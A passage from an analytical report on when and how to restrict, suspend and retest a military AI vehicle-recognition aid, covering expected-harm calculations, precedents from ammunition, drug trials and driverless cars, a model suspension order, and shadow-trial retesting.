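| 50% | 27% | 2.4 | 88% | 5.9 |
| 75% | 52% | 3.9 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 77% | 5.3 | 99% | 6.5 |

After ten clean flags, the developer would keep using the aid in towns and the tester would not. Continued use has the lowest total if the starting chance of the bad rate was below about 24%, and a lower total than suspension if it was below about 56%. So when there is only an evidence gap, the choice depends heavily on what people believed before the test. After the wrong flag, these beliefs hardly matter, because continued use is best only if the starting chance was below about 1.6%.

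A single wrong flag has this much influence partly because the example allows only two error rates. By itself, the error is weak evidence that the aid exceeds its 1% limit. If officials also considered a 2% rate and initially thought all three rates equally likely, the probability of the 10% rate after the wrong flag would be 62% instead of 88%. Continued use would still cause 4.7 harmful errors, so the ranking would not change.

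Suspension becomes the best choice if analysts get much worse at checking the flags and catch fewer than 40% of errors. If they catch only 30% after months of routine, for example, the aid causes 2.1 harmful errors in open terrain, against 1.8 for the fallback. An authority that has never measured this rate cannot be confident that even restricted use is safe.

A more error-prone fallback favours continued use. If searching by eye caused more than about 0.6 harmful errors per 100 flags, twice the assumed figure, continued use in towns would be better than restriction after ten clean flags. The calculation counts only wrong identifications, so a unit that misses more enemy vehicles without the aid would have to add the resulting harm to the fallback's total.

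The average of 2.4 harmful errors from continued use can also mislead, because continued use causes 0.9 if the good rate is true and 6.6 if the bad one is. This matters more when many units have the same aid, because any weakness it has in towns will probably affect all of them at once. With 20 units, continued use has a 73% chance of causing about 18 harmful errors and a 27% chance of causing about 132, while restriction causes about 30 either way. An official might reasonably accept a slightly worse average to rule out the chance of 132 errors.

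Treating all harmful errors as equal is also questionable, because most towns have more bystanders than open fields do. If an error in a town counts only 1.3 times as much as one in open terrain, then after ten clean flags suspension is already as good as continued use, and restriction is still better than both.

The calculation can guide the choice for the next few weeks, but it is a poor test of whether to resume using the aid in towns. If 12 more clean flags brought the total to 22, the chance that the aid has the bad rate would fall below 11%, and continued use would have the lowest expected harm. However, the example leaves out the possibility of a 3% error rate. An aid with that rate would pass 22 checks about half the time and cause twice as many harmful errors as the fallback. The approved standard requires 299 clean flags so that such an aid is also likely to be detected.

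### Restrictions that leak

The figure of 1.5 applies only if everyone obeys the restriction. In practice, an analyst may leave the aid on when a drone drifts over the edge of a town or when the shift is short-staffed.

Let s be the share of town use that continues despite the order. After the wrong eleventh flag, the expected number of harmful errors under the restriction is

0.6 + 5.3s + 0.9(1 − s)

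Restriction causes fewer harmful errors than the 2.7 for suspension only if s, the share of town flags that still reach analysts who act on them, is below about 27%. (This figure is unrelated to the 27% chance of the bad rate.) If more than about 80 of the 300 town flags still reach such analysts, officials should suspend the aid altogether. Before the wrong flag, restriction would have been better at any level of leakage, since even a restriction that everyone ignored would have caused 2.4 harmful errors, fewer than suspension.

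How often a restriction fails depends mainly on who or what enforces it. A written order depends on tired people remembering it. Software that hides the AI's flags whenever the drone's camera points inside a mapped boundary fails much less often, though it can fail if an enemy jams satellite navigation. If the logs record the location of each flag, then after a few days officials can measure how often the restriction fails.

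### Ammunition, drug trials and driverless cars

Other fields have had to separate continued use, restriction and suspension in their rules. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Supply Condition Codes* (2024) defines the one-letter codes that the American military uses to label its stocks. Code A means that anyone may have the item. Code B keeps it from particular units, activities or geographical areas because it has limited usefulness or a short remaining life. Code H condemns it. Code J suspends stock "where the true condition is not known", so a lack of knowledge is enough to justify suspension. Some items that have reached their expiry date go into code J until someone inspects or tests them, even if none has failed.

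Two further codes apply to ammunition that is unfit for ordinary combat use but still useful. Units may use code T ammunition only for training. Code N suspends ammunition except for emergency combat use. An AI system could have a status like code N, in which units keep it installed but need a named commander's order to use it. The commander might give that order if the fallback fails during an attack. But a unit in a long war may treat every day as an emergency.

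The U.S. Army's *Malfunctions Involving Ammunition and Explosives Policy* (2023) covers suspending and restricting ammunition after a malfunction, and the Army publishes a quarterly list of the munitions affected. A restriction might limit a type of shell to certain guns or a range of temperatures. Under *SB 742-1*, an Army bulletin on inspecting stored ammunition, suspicion of a critical defect is enough for a suspension. Investigators then decide whether to release the ammunition, rework it or dispose of it. A temporary suspension by one service applies to every service's stocks, although a service that disagrees may release its own. A permanent suspension generally applies only to the service that issued it. This difference makes sense because a broad suspension is most useful while the cause is unknown, and each service can later weigh the findings against its own needs.

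*Identification of Responsibilities*, an older Army training text, describes how to handle suspect ammunition that the forces badly need. The unit stops firing it, and the local ammunition officer suspends the lot. If a wider suspension would seriously harm readiness, the responsible command issues a temporary one and sends a statement of the impact to a more senior general for approval. When the need is pressing, therefore, someone more senior makes the decision, and the ammunition stays out of use in the meantime.

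Ammunition is easier to restrict than software because a storekeeper can lock up a faulty lot, and the rounds cannot be copied. But a lot resembles a software version in that its rounds, made in the same production run, may share the same defect.

Drug regulation offers a closer parallel to suspending a system for insufficient evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *IND Application Procedures* describes the clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends trials of an experimental drug. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants and an application that lacks the information needed to assess the risks. On the second ground, the FDA can impose a hold without showing that the drug is dangerous.

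FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2023), the procedure for vaccines and other biological products, distinguishes a full hold, which stops every study under an application, from a partial hold, which stops only one study or part of one. An order suspending the recognition aid only in towns would be a partial hold.

Not every gap in the evidence justifies suspending a system. *FDA's New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that an omission from the brochure telling trial doctors what is known about a drug may be of minimal significance, so the agency must find the omission material before it can justify a hold. By the same reasoning, officials could ignore that nobody has tested the aid on yellow tractors in particular, but not that almost nobody has tested it in towns.

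When the regulator puts a drug trial on hold, the trial may not recruit anyone new and existing patients normally come off the drug, but the regulator can let them continue if that is safer for them. A military unit in the middle of an operation may be in a similar position, since changing its method of identification halfway through could cause more mistakes than finishing with the aid. For trials without adequate controls, the regulator may also impose a hold because another drug offers a better balance of benefit and risk. The equivalent here is to compare the AI system with its fallback.

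Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the agency tries to resolve the problem with the trial's sponsor before imposing a hold. After imposing one, it has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the agency has another 30 days to decide whether the trial may resume. If all the trials under an application stay on hold for a year or more, the agency may consider making the application inactive. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the agency generally proposes ending the permission altogether only after trying informal talks or, where appropriate, a hold. Insufficient information can be a ground for termination too, so a sponsor that doesn't supply what is missing may eventually lose its permission.

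California's rules for driverless cars are a good example of an enforceable restriction. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes how the department can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it. Before these rules, the department could suspend or revoke a permit after 30 days' written notice on grounds such as a failure to maintain financial responsibility, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*. A month's notice would let the recognition aid produce another 300 flags in towns, though it may be fair to a company whose insurance has lapsed.

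The new rules also let local emergency officials close an area electronically. A company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message, and the department may restrict or suspend its permit if cars violate the order. The company can do this because it controls every car remotely and knows where each one is. A military unit with an intermittent data link may not be able to, and its commander may object to anyone outside the command having that control. Still, a restriction that takes effect in software within minutes is much easier to rely on than one that must pass through three headquarters.

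### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is insufficient, the outcome often depends on who has to supply more. Hegseth issued a counter-drone memo in September 2026, after a series of unauthorised drone flights over American bases. The memo describes delay as a risk and requires signed reasons for refusals, which puts pressure on anyone who wants to refuse a request. ExecutiveGov reports that every approval hurdle must have an owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes, and that refusals go to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If no answer comes within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.

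According to Vincent, the corrected memo of 5 November has officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The task force has used this idea before. In the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*, its director, Ross, says that people often talk about the risk of action and that he wants them to consider what might happen if they do nothing.

Investigators look for the official who approved a weapon when it hits the wrong target, but if a drone kills soldiers because a jammer was still awaiting a signature, the official who delayed signing may never hear about it. People who answer for only one of these harms will tend to cause too much of the other. The recognition aid example supports this argument up to a limit, since after ten clean flags a full suspension does slightly more harm than continued use.

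Hegseth also wants officials to reuse clearances that another service or agency has given to a component, configuration or use case, when commanders face the same threat. Reuse saves time and is probably harmless for a radio or a battery. But the same threat can appear in very different surroundings, and an AI recognition model that one service cleared for small drones over a desert may perform badly at a port, among birds and cargo cranes.

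The memo is less permissive than it sounds. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memo does not authorise compromises to public safety. Its interim approvals depend on testing that supports a low or manageable risk, so the recognition aid would qualify in open terrain but would be unlikely to qualify in towns. The memo would not decide the aid's case, because it applies only to counter-drone equipment and to requests for approval. But if other parts of the Pentagon adopted its approach, an official who suspended a system might have to justify doing so, while the unit that wanted to keep using it might have to prove very little.

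*US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026) describes a November agreement among five federal departments that includes a process for evaluating counter-drone technologies before deployment. This is in some tension with the same administration's desire for faster approvals, but both are possible if the tests are ready when the request arrives.

On the precautionary view, anyone who wants to use a dangerous system must show that it is safe enough, and failure to do so is a reason to stop. California comes close to this for new autonomous vehicle permits. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas, and must have tested its vehicles enough to satisfy the Department of Motor Vehicles that they pose no unreasonable risk. The rules do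 not define "unreasonable risk", so the department decides how much proof is enough.

The case for precaution in war rests largely on who bears the risk. A truck driver in a town did not agree to the use of the recognition aid, may not know that it exists, and has no way to challenge its test results. The armed forces chose the aid and can pay for more tests. If doubters had to prove that it fails in towns, the programme would also have little reason to test it there, because the aid would stay in service without those tests.

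Taken literally, the precautionary view requires proof of safety that no method can supply. Nobody has proved that tired analysts searching by eye are safe either. If the rule also applied to them, the unit could not look for vehicles at all. Applying it only to the new system could keep a worse method in use indefinitely just because it came first. A fairer rule would require evidence that the system does no more harm than the fallback and meets its approved standard.

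Treating delay as a risk has a similar weakness. Delay does harm only if the system works, and the missing evidence was needed to determine whether it does. An official who records losing the aid in towns as a "risk of inaction" has assumed that the aid would have helped there.

Existing rules divide the burden between the two sides. A drug company must supply the information about its product, but under the procedure for biological products, it may start the trial 30 days after the regulator receives the application unless the regulator objects. Hegseth's 30-day rule is more cautious here, because without a response the case only goes to his office. In California, the burden shifts to the department once a company has its permit. The department may revoke the permit if it finds that the cars pose an unreasonable risk, which would normally require evidence. But if the company makes any of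 seven specified changes, such as to the level of automation or the days of operation, it needs a modified permit and must provide more evidence.

The Californian arrangement would suit military AI well. A unit that keeps using a system within its tested conditions should not have to justify that use again every month, and anyone who wants to stop it should have to give a reason. A unit that takes the system into new conditions should have to supply evidence for using it there. For the recognition aid, officials would presume in favour of use in open terrain and against it in towns, which leads to the same restriction as the calculation. An urgent need could still justify an exception, through a signed waiver with an end date.

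The starting odds connect the two approaches. A rule that presumes the aid works until someone shows otherwise sets low starting odds for the bad rate, and the calculation favours continued use when those odds are below about 24%. A precautionary rule sets them higher. People who disagree about the burden of proof may therefore agree about every test result and still choose differently. It would help if they stated their starting odds before seeing the results, because otherwise an official who has already decided to keep the aid can always find odds that justify it.

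### Suspensions provoked by an enemy

An enemy that can't defeat a system might get its owner to switch it off. If the enemy has to move tanks through a town on Friday, it would benefit from the recognition aid going out of service on Thursday. It could disguise civilian trucks as armoured vehicles so that the aid flags them wrongly, or release a forged video of a strike and blame the aid for it. An intruder in the unit's network could alter the error log.

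Officials should treat forged evidence differently from decoys. A forged video or an altered log is not evidence about the aid's accuracy, so once investigators have exposed it, officials can lift the restriction it caused. A decoy that fools the aid does show a weakness, and the driver of a truck disguised with plywood is in danger regardless of who disguised it.

If officials suspect a trick, a wrong flag is weaker evidence about the aid's error rate on ordinary vehicles. Suppose that since the tenth flag, 5% of flags in towns have come from decoys that always fool the aid. A wrong eleventh flag then has a probability of about 14.5% at the bad rate and 5.5% at the good one, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 20. The chance of the bad rate on ordinary vehicles rises to 49%, not 88%. With 300 ordinary flags in towns, continued use would still cause about 3.7 harmful errors, more than either restriction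 or suspension, even without counting errors caused by decoys. In this case officials would reach the same decision whether or not they knew that the enemy had staged the wrong flag.

If officials restrict the aid only where decoys have appeared, the enemy spends effort and reveals a technique but only forces analysts there to search by eye. The enemy gains even less if the analysts have rehearsed this fallback well. Random checks also make the system harder to discredit, because an enemy can stage a memorable incident more easily than it can control which flags the checkers will draw. The authority can publish the kinds of event that stop a system but should keep the exact alarm limits secret.

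However, a unit that wants to keep its aid could blame every wrong flag on enemy deception. Officials should therefore discount an error only after someone outside the unit finds specific evidence of a trick, such as the remains of a decoy. The restriction should stay in place during the search.

The enemy may also want the aid to stay in use. An enemy that has learned to make it flag the wrong things can place a decoy beside a school and wait for a strike, which could help the enemy far more, as propaganda, than a week's suspension would. Fear of being manipulated into a suspension is therefore a poor reason to keep using the aid where the enemy is known to be able to fool it.

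## Writing the order and taking the system out of use

Suppose the eleventh flag in a town proves wrong, and officials issue a written order restricting the recognition aid to open terrain. A week later, the logs show that analysts still acted on 28 of the 70 flags from towns. That is 40%, well above the roughly 27% at which suspension becomes the better choice, so the authority decides to suspend the aid. The suspension order must be clear enough for a tired night shift to follow without calling for clarification.

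### What the order must state

| The order must state | Model order for the recognition aid |
|---|---|
| System, version and function | Vehicle recognition aid, version 4.2, and any model derived from it, under any name and inside any other tool. Do not show its flags to anyone making an operational decision. |
| Units and theatres | All units in the northern theatre, including copies in storage. |
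| Start time | 06:00 on 14 May. Start no mission with the aid after that. Analysts already on a mission may use it until 08:00. |
| Reason and evidence gap | Testers have checked 11 flags in towns, and one was wrong. This is compatible with an error rate of up to 36%, against a limit of 1%. The restriction to open terrain has not kept the aid out of use in towns. |
| Permitted exceptions | Shadow operation. A major general may also allow the aid for one mission if an attack is under way and analysts cannot search the video in time without it, and must report this to the test office within 24 hours. |
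| Fallback | Analysts search the video by eye. A second source confirms each vehicle before anyone nominates it as a target. |
| Evidence required | For open terrain, a week of logs showing that software hides every flag from a mapped town. For towns, a test of the version in service that meets the approved standard. |
| Person responsible for obtaining it | The programme manager, by name. |
| Review date | 13 June. |
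| Who may lift the order | The risk owner, by name, with written advice from the test office. |
| Confirmation | Each unit reports within 24 hours how many copies it holds and that it has stopped using them. |

The model order gives two separate conditions under "evidence required" because the authority has two separate problems. Nobody doubts the 299 clean flags from open terrain, so the aid can return there as soon as software enforces the boundary. With a single condition, analysts in open country would have to wait for the tests in towns. (How to run those tests, and how to judge the results, is a separate matter.)

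The exception follows a US Army regulation. *Army Equipment Safety and Maintenance Notification System* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, lets a commander depart temporarily from a safety message only when combat or a life-and-death emergency is urgent enough to outweigh the consequences of continued use. The commander must be at least a major general, or a civilian of equivalent grade, and must notify the command that issued the message. The high rank keeps exceptions rare, but a major general may be asleep when an attack begins, so the order should name a deputy.

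An order that lifts a suspension needs similar care. When the US Navy cancels a directive to modify aircraft, the cancellation has to state whether units keep or remove the modifications they have already installed, according to *Technical Directives*, an older Navy training text. Some units may have updated the suspended aid's software while others have not, so an order to "resume use" could put several versions back into service when only one has passed the tests.

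### Emergency and deliberate orders

An official gives an emergency order at once, without hearing from anyone first, and must review it within a fixed time. An official gives a deliberate order only after the system's users and supplier have had a chance to respond. Users know which missions depend on the system and whether the fallback works. The supplier knows which other products contain the same model, and may have test results from another customer.

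Officials could base their questions for the supplier on Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, which lists what a contractor's incident report must contain. The list includes the models and environments affected, whether anyone has altered the weights, training data or safety systems, the likely effect on missions, and what the company has done to contain the problem.

The harm from waiting for these answers depends on the evidence. When testers had only ten clean flags from towns, continued use would have caused 0.9 more harmful errors in 30 days than a restriction, or about 0.2 during a week-long hearing. After the wrong flag, the difference rises to 4.4 errors in 30 days, or about one a week. Across 20 units, a week-long hearing would result in about four additional harmful errors in the first case and about 21 in the second. A deliberate order is therefore reasonable for many evidence gaps,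 while adverse evidence or suspected tampering usually calls for an emergency order.

Officials can also combine the two by imposing an emergency restriction on the doubtful use and holding the hearing while it is in force.

An emergency order can leave out most of the reasoning, but it needs to state what to stop, where and when, what to do instead, whom to call, and when the review is due. For the recognition aid, a review within 72 hours would be sensible. The date should be firm, because officials could otherwise use emergency orders to avoid hearing objections. At the review, someone other than the official who gave the order should confirm, narrow or lift it, because people tend to defend decisions they made in a hurry.

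### Safety messages, grounding bulletins and enforcement notices

The US Army sends safety-of-flight messages about aircraft and safety-of-use messages about other equipment, each in three categories. An emergency message immediately stops the use of all or part of a fleet. An operational message limits what the equipment may do, and a technical message deals with defects, for example by ordering an inspection before further use. The Army always follows an emergency message with an operational or technical one.

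The Army's chief of staff or vice chief authorises emergency safety messages. Army Materiel Command, which looks after equipment in service, approves most other safety messages. Its subordinate commands send all of them, including the emergency ones. Each receiving command must acknowledge a safety message within 24 hours and pass it on immediately. If a command has not confirmed both steps after three working days, the issuer sends the message again.

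This procedure can be slow for software. The responsible office has 24 hours to draft an emergency message, consultation normally takes up to 72 hours, and dispatch may take another 24. If every step takes the full time, the procedure lasts five days, during which the recognition aid would raise about 50 more flags in towns. The regulation partly compensates for the delay by requiring the command that discovers the danger to telephone the responsible offices and reduce the risk itself while it waits. A commander can likewise reduce the risk from an AI system by pausing it locally.

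Naval aviation's technical directives include bulletins that can ground aircraft. *Technical Directive*, also from a training text, explains that naval aviation's central engineering and technical offices issue these directives. If approval would take too long, the commands that control the aircraft can issue interim ones. A US Navy (2005) instruction covers the engineering risk reviews that support bulletins and flight restrictions, including any that might ground aircraft or prevent missile launches.

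The directives fall into four categories: immediate, urgent, routine and record purpose. *Ordering Printed Technical Directives* states that an immediate-action directive applies to equipment "in the operational employment under which the adverse safety condition exists". Like a partial hold on a drug trial, it can stop one use of the equipment while its other uses continue.

An urgent-action directive lets units accept a risk for a limited time, and they must ground the aircraft if they miss the deadline. The same approach suits an AI system that lacks evidence when the possible harm is modest. The authority could allow use to continue for 30 days while testers collect the missing evidence, and use would stop automatically if they had not finished by then. Units document the work that a directive requires, and a weekly list of new directives helps them notice any that they never received.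 But because the list is weekly, a unit that missed a directive may use dangerous equipment for several days before finding out.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 provides for two main kinds of enforcement notice. An improvement notice sets a deadline for correcting a breach. A prohibition notice stops an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury, immediately if necessary, and must specify what creates the risk. An appeal puts an improvement notice on hold, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal directs otherwise. Likewise, a supplier's objection to the suspension of an AI system should not by itself restart the system.

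The Health and Safety Executive, the civilian regulator, cannot prosecute the defence ministry, so it issues Crown notices, which are equivalent to its statutory notices but do not have the force of statute. Within the ministry, the Defence Safety Authority issues broadly similar notices. An inspector serves a notice on the person in control of the activity, so there is little doubt that they received it. This works well for a workshop or a firing range, but if the notice covers software on hundreds of laptops, the recipient still has to find and tell everyone who has a copy.

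### What it means to halt a system safely

The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to halt an AI system with unacceptable risks "in a safe manner". Its directive does not explain the phrase, though a later paragraph on failures distinguishes systems that "fail safe" from those that "fail operational". In engineering, a system that fails safe usually goes into a harmless state, while one that fails operational keeps performing its essential function, perhaps less well. Staff face the same choice when they stop a system deliberately. If an analyst turns off the recognition aid, the flags disappear and the video keeps playing, which is harmless as long as somebody is watching it. But if an air base turns off its only defence against drones during an attack, people may die within minutes.

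An abrupt stop is more dangerous than a short delay when the system is controlling something in motion or protecting people, and nobody is ready to take over. For example, a convoy of driverless lorries should leave a narrow bridge before it halts. The delay should last only as long as the handover takes, and the order should set a time limit, because a suspension to be carried out "when operationally convenient" could be postponed indefinitely.

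The model order allows two hours for missions under way. At the restriction's 40% leak rate, the unit makes about 3.3 harmful errors in 30 days, so two more hours add less than 0.01 to the expected number, a small enough increase to accept for an orderly handover. If officials suspect that someone has tampered with the aid, they can no longer rely on this estimate and should stop using the aid at once, even in the middle of a mission.

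### The sequence of a safe stop

To stop using the system, the unit starts no new missions with it, puts the fallback in place, and then hands over or finishes each current mission. For the recognition aid, the handover has to identify the stretches of video nobody has searched, or the next analyst will assume that a road with no flags is empty. The unit may be unable to stop a weapon already in flight. Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would require any weapon exempted from the bill's general ban to end an engagement, or request operator input, if it cannot complete the engagement within its approved limits.

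The next step is to deal with the systems that use the aid's outputs. The aid's flags might feed a shared map, which feeds a route planner. If the flags just stop, the planner may treat the absence of flags as an absence of enemy vehicles and send a convoy down the wrong road. The map therefore has to show that the feed is suspended, and the planner has to stop relying on the feed. The UK Ministry of Defence already requires staff to consider failures that cascade between connected systems, and they can use the same analysis to plan a suspension.

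A wrong flag from last week may still be on a target list after the aid has been withdrawn. British rules require a label on any product made with AI, which helps staff find such flags. That label is not enough to identify flags from version 4.2, so the unit's records must also link each flag to a version. Staff should then recheck flags from towns if those flags could still lead to a strike, starting with the most urgent.

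Coalition partners may have the same model, and the authority can't order them to stop using it. It can warn them, explain what evidence is missing as far as secrecy allows, and ask what they intend to do. The US Army keeps records of the foreign governments that have received its equipment and sends them safety messages through its military assistance channels. The same records would be useful for software, though they would not include a partner that bought the model directly from the supplier.

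If a partner keeps using the system, its flags may still appear on the suspending unit's screens through a shared map. The order should require staff to filter out these flags or label them as unsuitable for targeting. British rules provide some basis for this, because the responsible officer must be satisfied that AI from abroad meets British policy before British forces use it.

Copies on drones, vehicles and field laptops may be out of contact for days. The authority needs a list of them, and someone may have to deliver the order by hand. The list should also include stored copies. The US Army Reserve's *USAR Regulation 750-1* (2021) requires sites that store equipment to apply safety-of-use messages to it and report when they have done so. Developers could instead make each copy stop working unless it renews a licence every few days, but an enemy who jams the network could then disable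 every copy, including those that work well.

Administrators can now revoke access credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let people and other software reach the model. Revoking them earlier could have cut off an unfinished mission. Administrators should first check what else each key opens, because one key may serve both the recognition aid and the video archive that analysts need for the fallback. Investigators and anyone running the aid in shadow operation need separate access. Revoking credentials does not stop a copy that runs on a laptop without a login.

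Preserving the logs takes longest, but it has to begin before anyone shuts the system down. Many systems delete old records automatically, and a 30-day deletion rule would destroy the earliest evidence before the review on 13 June. The unit should switch off deletion and copy the model file, its settings, the flags, the analysts' responses and the video for each flag. It also needs a random sample of unflagged video to find out what the aid missed. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract has to give the authority a right to the logs, since a supplier facing blame has little reason to hand them over voluntarily.

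### How orders fail, and how the records show it

Some units never hear about an order. A missing acknowledgement is the easiest sign to spot, but a headquarters can acknowledge an order that never reaches its analysts. The US Army regulation requires commands to confirm that they have passed messages on. Auditors use its checklist to check whether messages reach the user and whether anyone validates the compliance reports, and they must base their findings on actual tests, such as sampling or direct observation. For the recognition aid, the most informative test would be to search the logs for flags that analysts acted on after 08:00 on 14 May.

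Reporting deadlines can also hide the problem. If a message sets no deadline, the Army regulation gives commands five working days to report compliance but gives the users of the equipment 15, so a command could report before some of its units have reported to it. A later deadline for headquarters than for their units would avoid this.

The US Army Reserve records compliance in a central database, and its standard is that no equipment should be overdue. Coordinators also check serial numbers and ownership, and commands must report when units form, disband or move to another command. These checks matter because equipment missing from the database cannot appear as overdue. An authority can look for unlisted copies of an AI system by comparing its list with the supplier's download records and with scans of its own networks.

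A version can also stay in use despite an order because somebody has relabelled it. The supplier might fix a display bug and release version 4.3 with the same model inside, perhaps without meaning to evade the order. The records would show every copy of 4.2 out of use and a new version in service without new test results. Engineers can compare digital fingerprints of the two model files. Identical fingerprints show that the model has not changed, but even trivial retraining changes the fingerprint, so engineers should also run both versions on the same few hundred video clips, including ones that the old version got wrong. If the new version makes nearly all the same mistakes, it probably has the same weakness.

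The same AI model may remain available through another tool. An analyst who loses the recognition aid might turn to a mapping program that sends video to the same model and marks vehicles on the map. The aid's logs would show no violation, so the evidence would have to come from the mapping program's usage or the records of whoever hosts the model. If the aid's 30 flags a day disappear on 14 May and the mapping program starts producing about 30 more a day than before, analysts have probably switched tools. They may have done so in good faith if the order named only the aid, which is why the model order covers the AI model inside any tool.

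Finally, a unit can obey the order completely and still do harm if its analysts have forgotten how to search video without help. Signs of this in the records would be a growing backlog of unsearched video, fewer vehicles found on roads that are as busy as before, more errors in random checks, and more requests for exceptions. If analysts without the aid made 0.6 harmful errors for every 100 flags the aid would have raised, twice the assumed rate, the suspension would cause 5.4 harmful errors in 30 days, compared with about 3.8 under the leaking restriction it replaced.

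The UK Ministry of Defence considers it essential that training include situations that force people back to older ways of working. A unit could run one shift a month without the aid and record how many vehicles the analysts miss or misidentify. This would keep up the analysts' skills and give officials a measured error rate for the fallback before they need it. A unit that has never done this should rehearse before the order takes effect, if the danger allows time for it, or borrow analysts who still search by eye.

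## Collecting the missing evidence and deciding on return to use

From 14 May, analysts in the northern theatre may not act on the recognition aid's flags, so the aid no longer builds up a record on real missions. But under the order, analysts may use the aid in towns again only after a test there. Unless someone can test the aid during the suspension, nobody can collect the evidence needed to lift it, and the suspension could last indefinitely.

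### Ways to test a suspended system

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Accuracy on current targets, in current weather, against current enemy tactics | How analysts respond to flags | Weeks of checkers' time |
| Replay of recorded missions | How several versions perform on the same real video, within hours | New enemy tactics, and anything the system would have changed during the mission | Low, if units kept the video and know what each vehicle was |
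| Simulation | Rare and dangerous situations, in large numbers | Whatever the simulator's makers left out | Building and validating the simulator |
| Test range | Performance on vehicles that testers placed themselves, including decoys | The clutter and variety of a real town | Land, vehicles and crews, for a few trials a day |
| Limited trial | How the system and its users perform together on real missions | Rare errors, because few units take part | Real harm if the system fails |

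Hospitals also use shadow operation, with the AI model frozen, and call it a silent trial. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. A new camera could similarly degrade the recognition aid without anyone noticing.

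Shadow operation can also reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. In an experiment on software components for robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that each shadow run exposed an average of 17 cases of policy drift and eight of unstable retries that isolated tests had missed.

With the aid, it is hard to find out what each flagged vehicle really was. A second camera has to record the vehicle when it is flagged, because it may be gone an hour later. Checkers may also face a dilemma if a hidden flag reveals a tank that the analysts have missed, because warning them would let the aid influence the mission again. Reviewing the flags a day later avoids this. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British study, also reviewed the AI's hidden outputs retrospectively. Meanwhile, the analysts search the same video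 by eye, so the checkers can also measure the fallback's error rate.

The order should specify how to run the shadow test, because a programme that only has to "run a shadow test" could choose an easy one. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review found no clear guidelines for silent trials, as these tests are called in medicine, and huge variation in how hospitals conduct them.

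Shadow operation can't show how people react to a system's output. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, makes this point about recommender systems, whose users never see the shadow predictions. For the aid, the unknown is what share of wrong flags analysts catch. If 1% of flags are wrong, the permitted limit, and analysts catch 80% of those, 0.2 harmful errors get through per 100 flags, against 0.3 for the fallback of searching by eye. If they catch less than 70%, an aid at the limit does more harm than the fallback. A live trial would measure this share very slowly, because at ten flags a day an aid at the limit produces one wrong flag every ten days. Testers could instead replay town video to off-duty analysts with deliberately wrong flags inserted.

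Replay is simple for the aid as long as its flags did not affect the recording. But if analysts zoomed in on flagged vehicles, the recording shows those vehicles unusually clearly. The problem is worse for systems that act. Salako and Muhammad explain that to judge whether a self-driving car needed to brake, assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, including how other drivers might have responded. They accept that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may not be definitive.

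Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out, because a thousand flags without an error in a simulated town are evidence about the aid only if the simulation resembles real towns. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, therefore requires testers to validate the simulation.

Live tests expose faults in how a system's parts work together, but they can be dangerous. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, based on Reuters reporting, describes a trial off California in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A source blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy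 software. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants test safety rules to account for the different risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew. Such rules would speed up testing, but the captain's accident shows that they must still protect people nearby.

A limited trial is the only method that tests everything at once, but also the only one that exposes the public to the system's errors. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that developers may deploy a car whose expected safety is acceptable but uncertain, if feedback then reduces the uncertainty quickly. Such a deployment is harder to justify for the recognition aid, because its mistakes look like its correct answers. A trial would need its own checkers. Officials would also need to set criteria for stopping it beforehand, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated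 software* (2026) recommends for limited rollouts.

The methods that need the fewest resources should come first because they can rule out a bad version within days. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical sequence that starts with tests on held-out data, followed by simulation, replay, shadow operation and limited use. Full use begins only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback. For the aid, only a random sample of live flags in shadow operation should count towards the approved standard, since the other methods do not reproduce the mix of vehicles in today's towns.

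### How long the retest takes

The unit's drones produce about ten town flags a day. To meet the approved standard, a test has to be long enough that an aid with a 1% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The more errors the test allows, the longer it has to be:

| Errors allowed | Flags needed | Days | Chance of passing if 0.2% are wrong | Chance of passing if 0.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
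| 0 | 299 | 30 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 48 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 63 | 87% | 39% |

An aid with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance (0.995^299) of passing the no-error test. A failed test therefore does not show that the aid's error rate exceeds the limit. To pass reliably, a programme has to build an aid much better than the standard or pay for a longer test.

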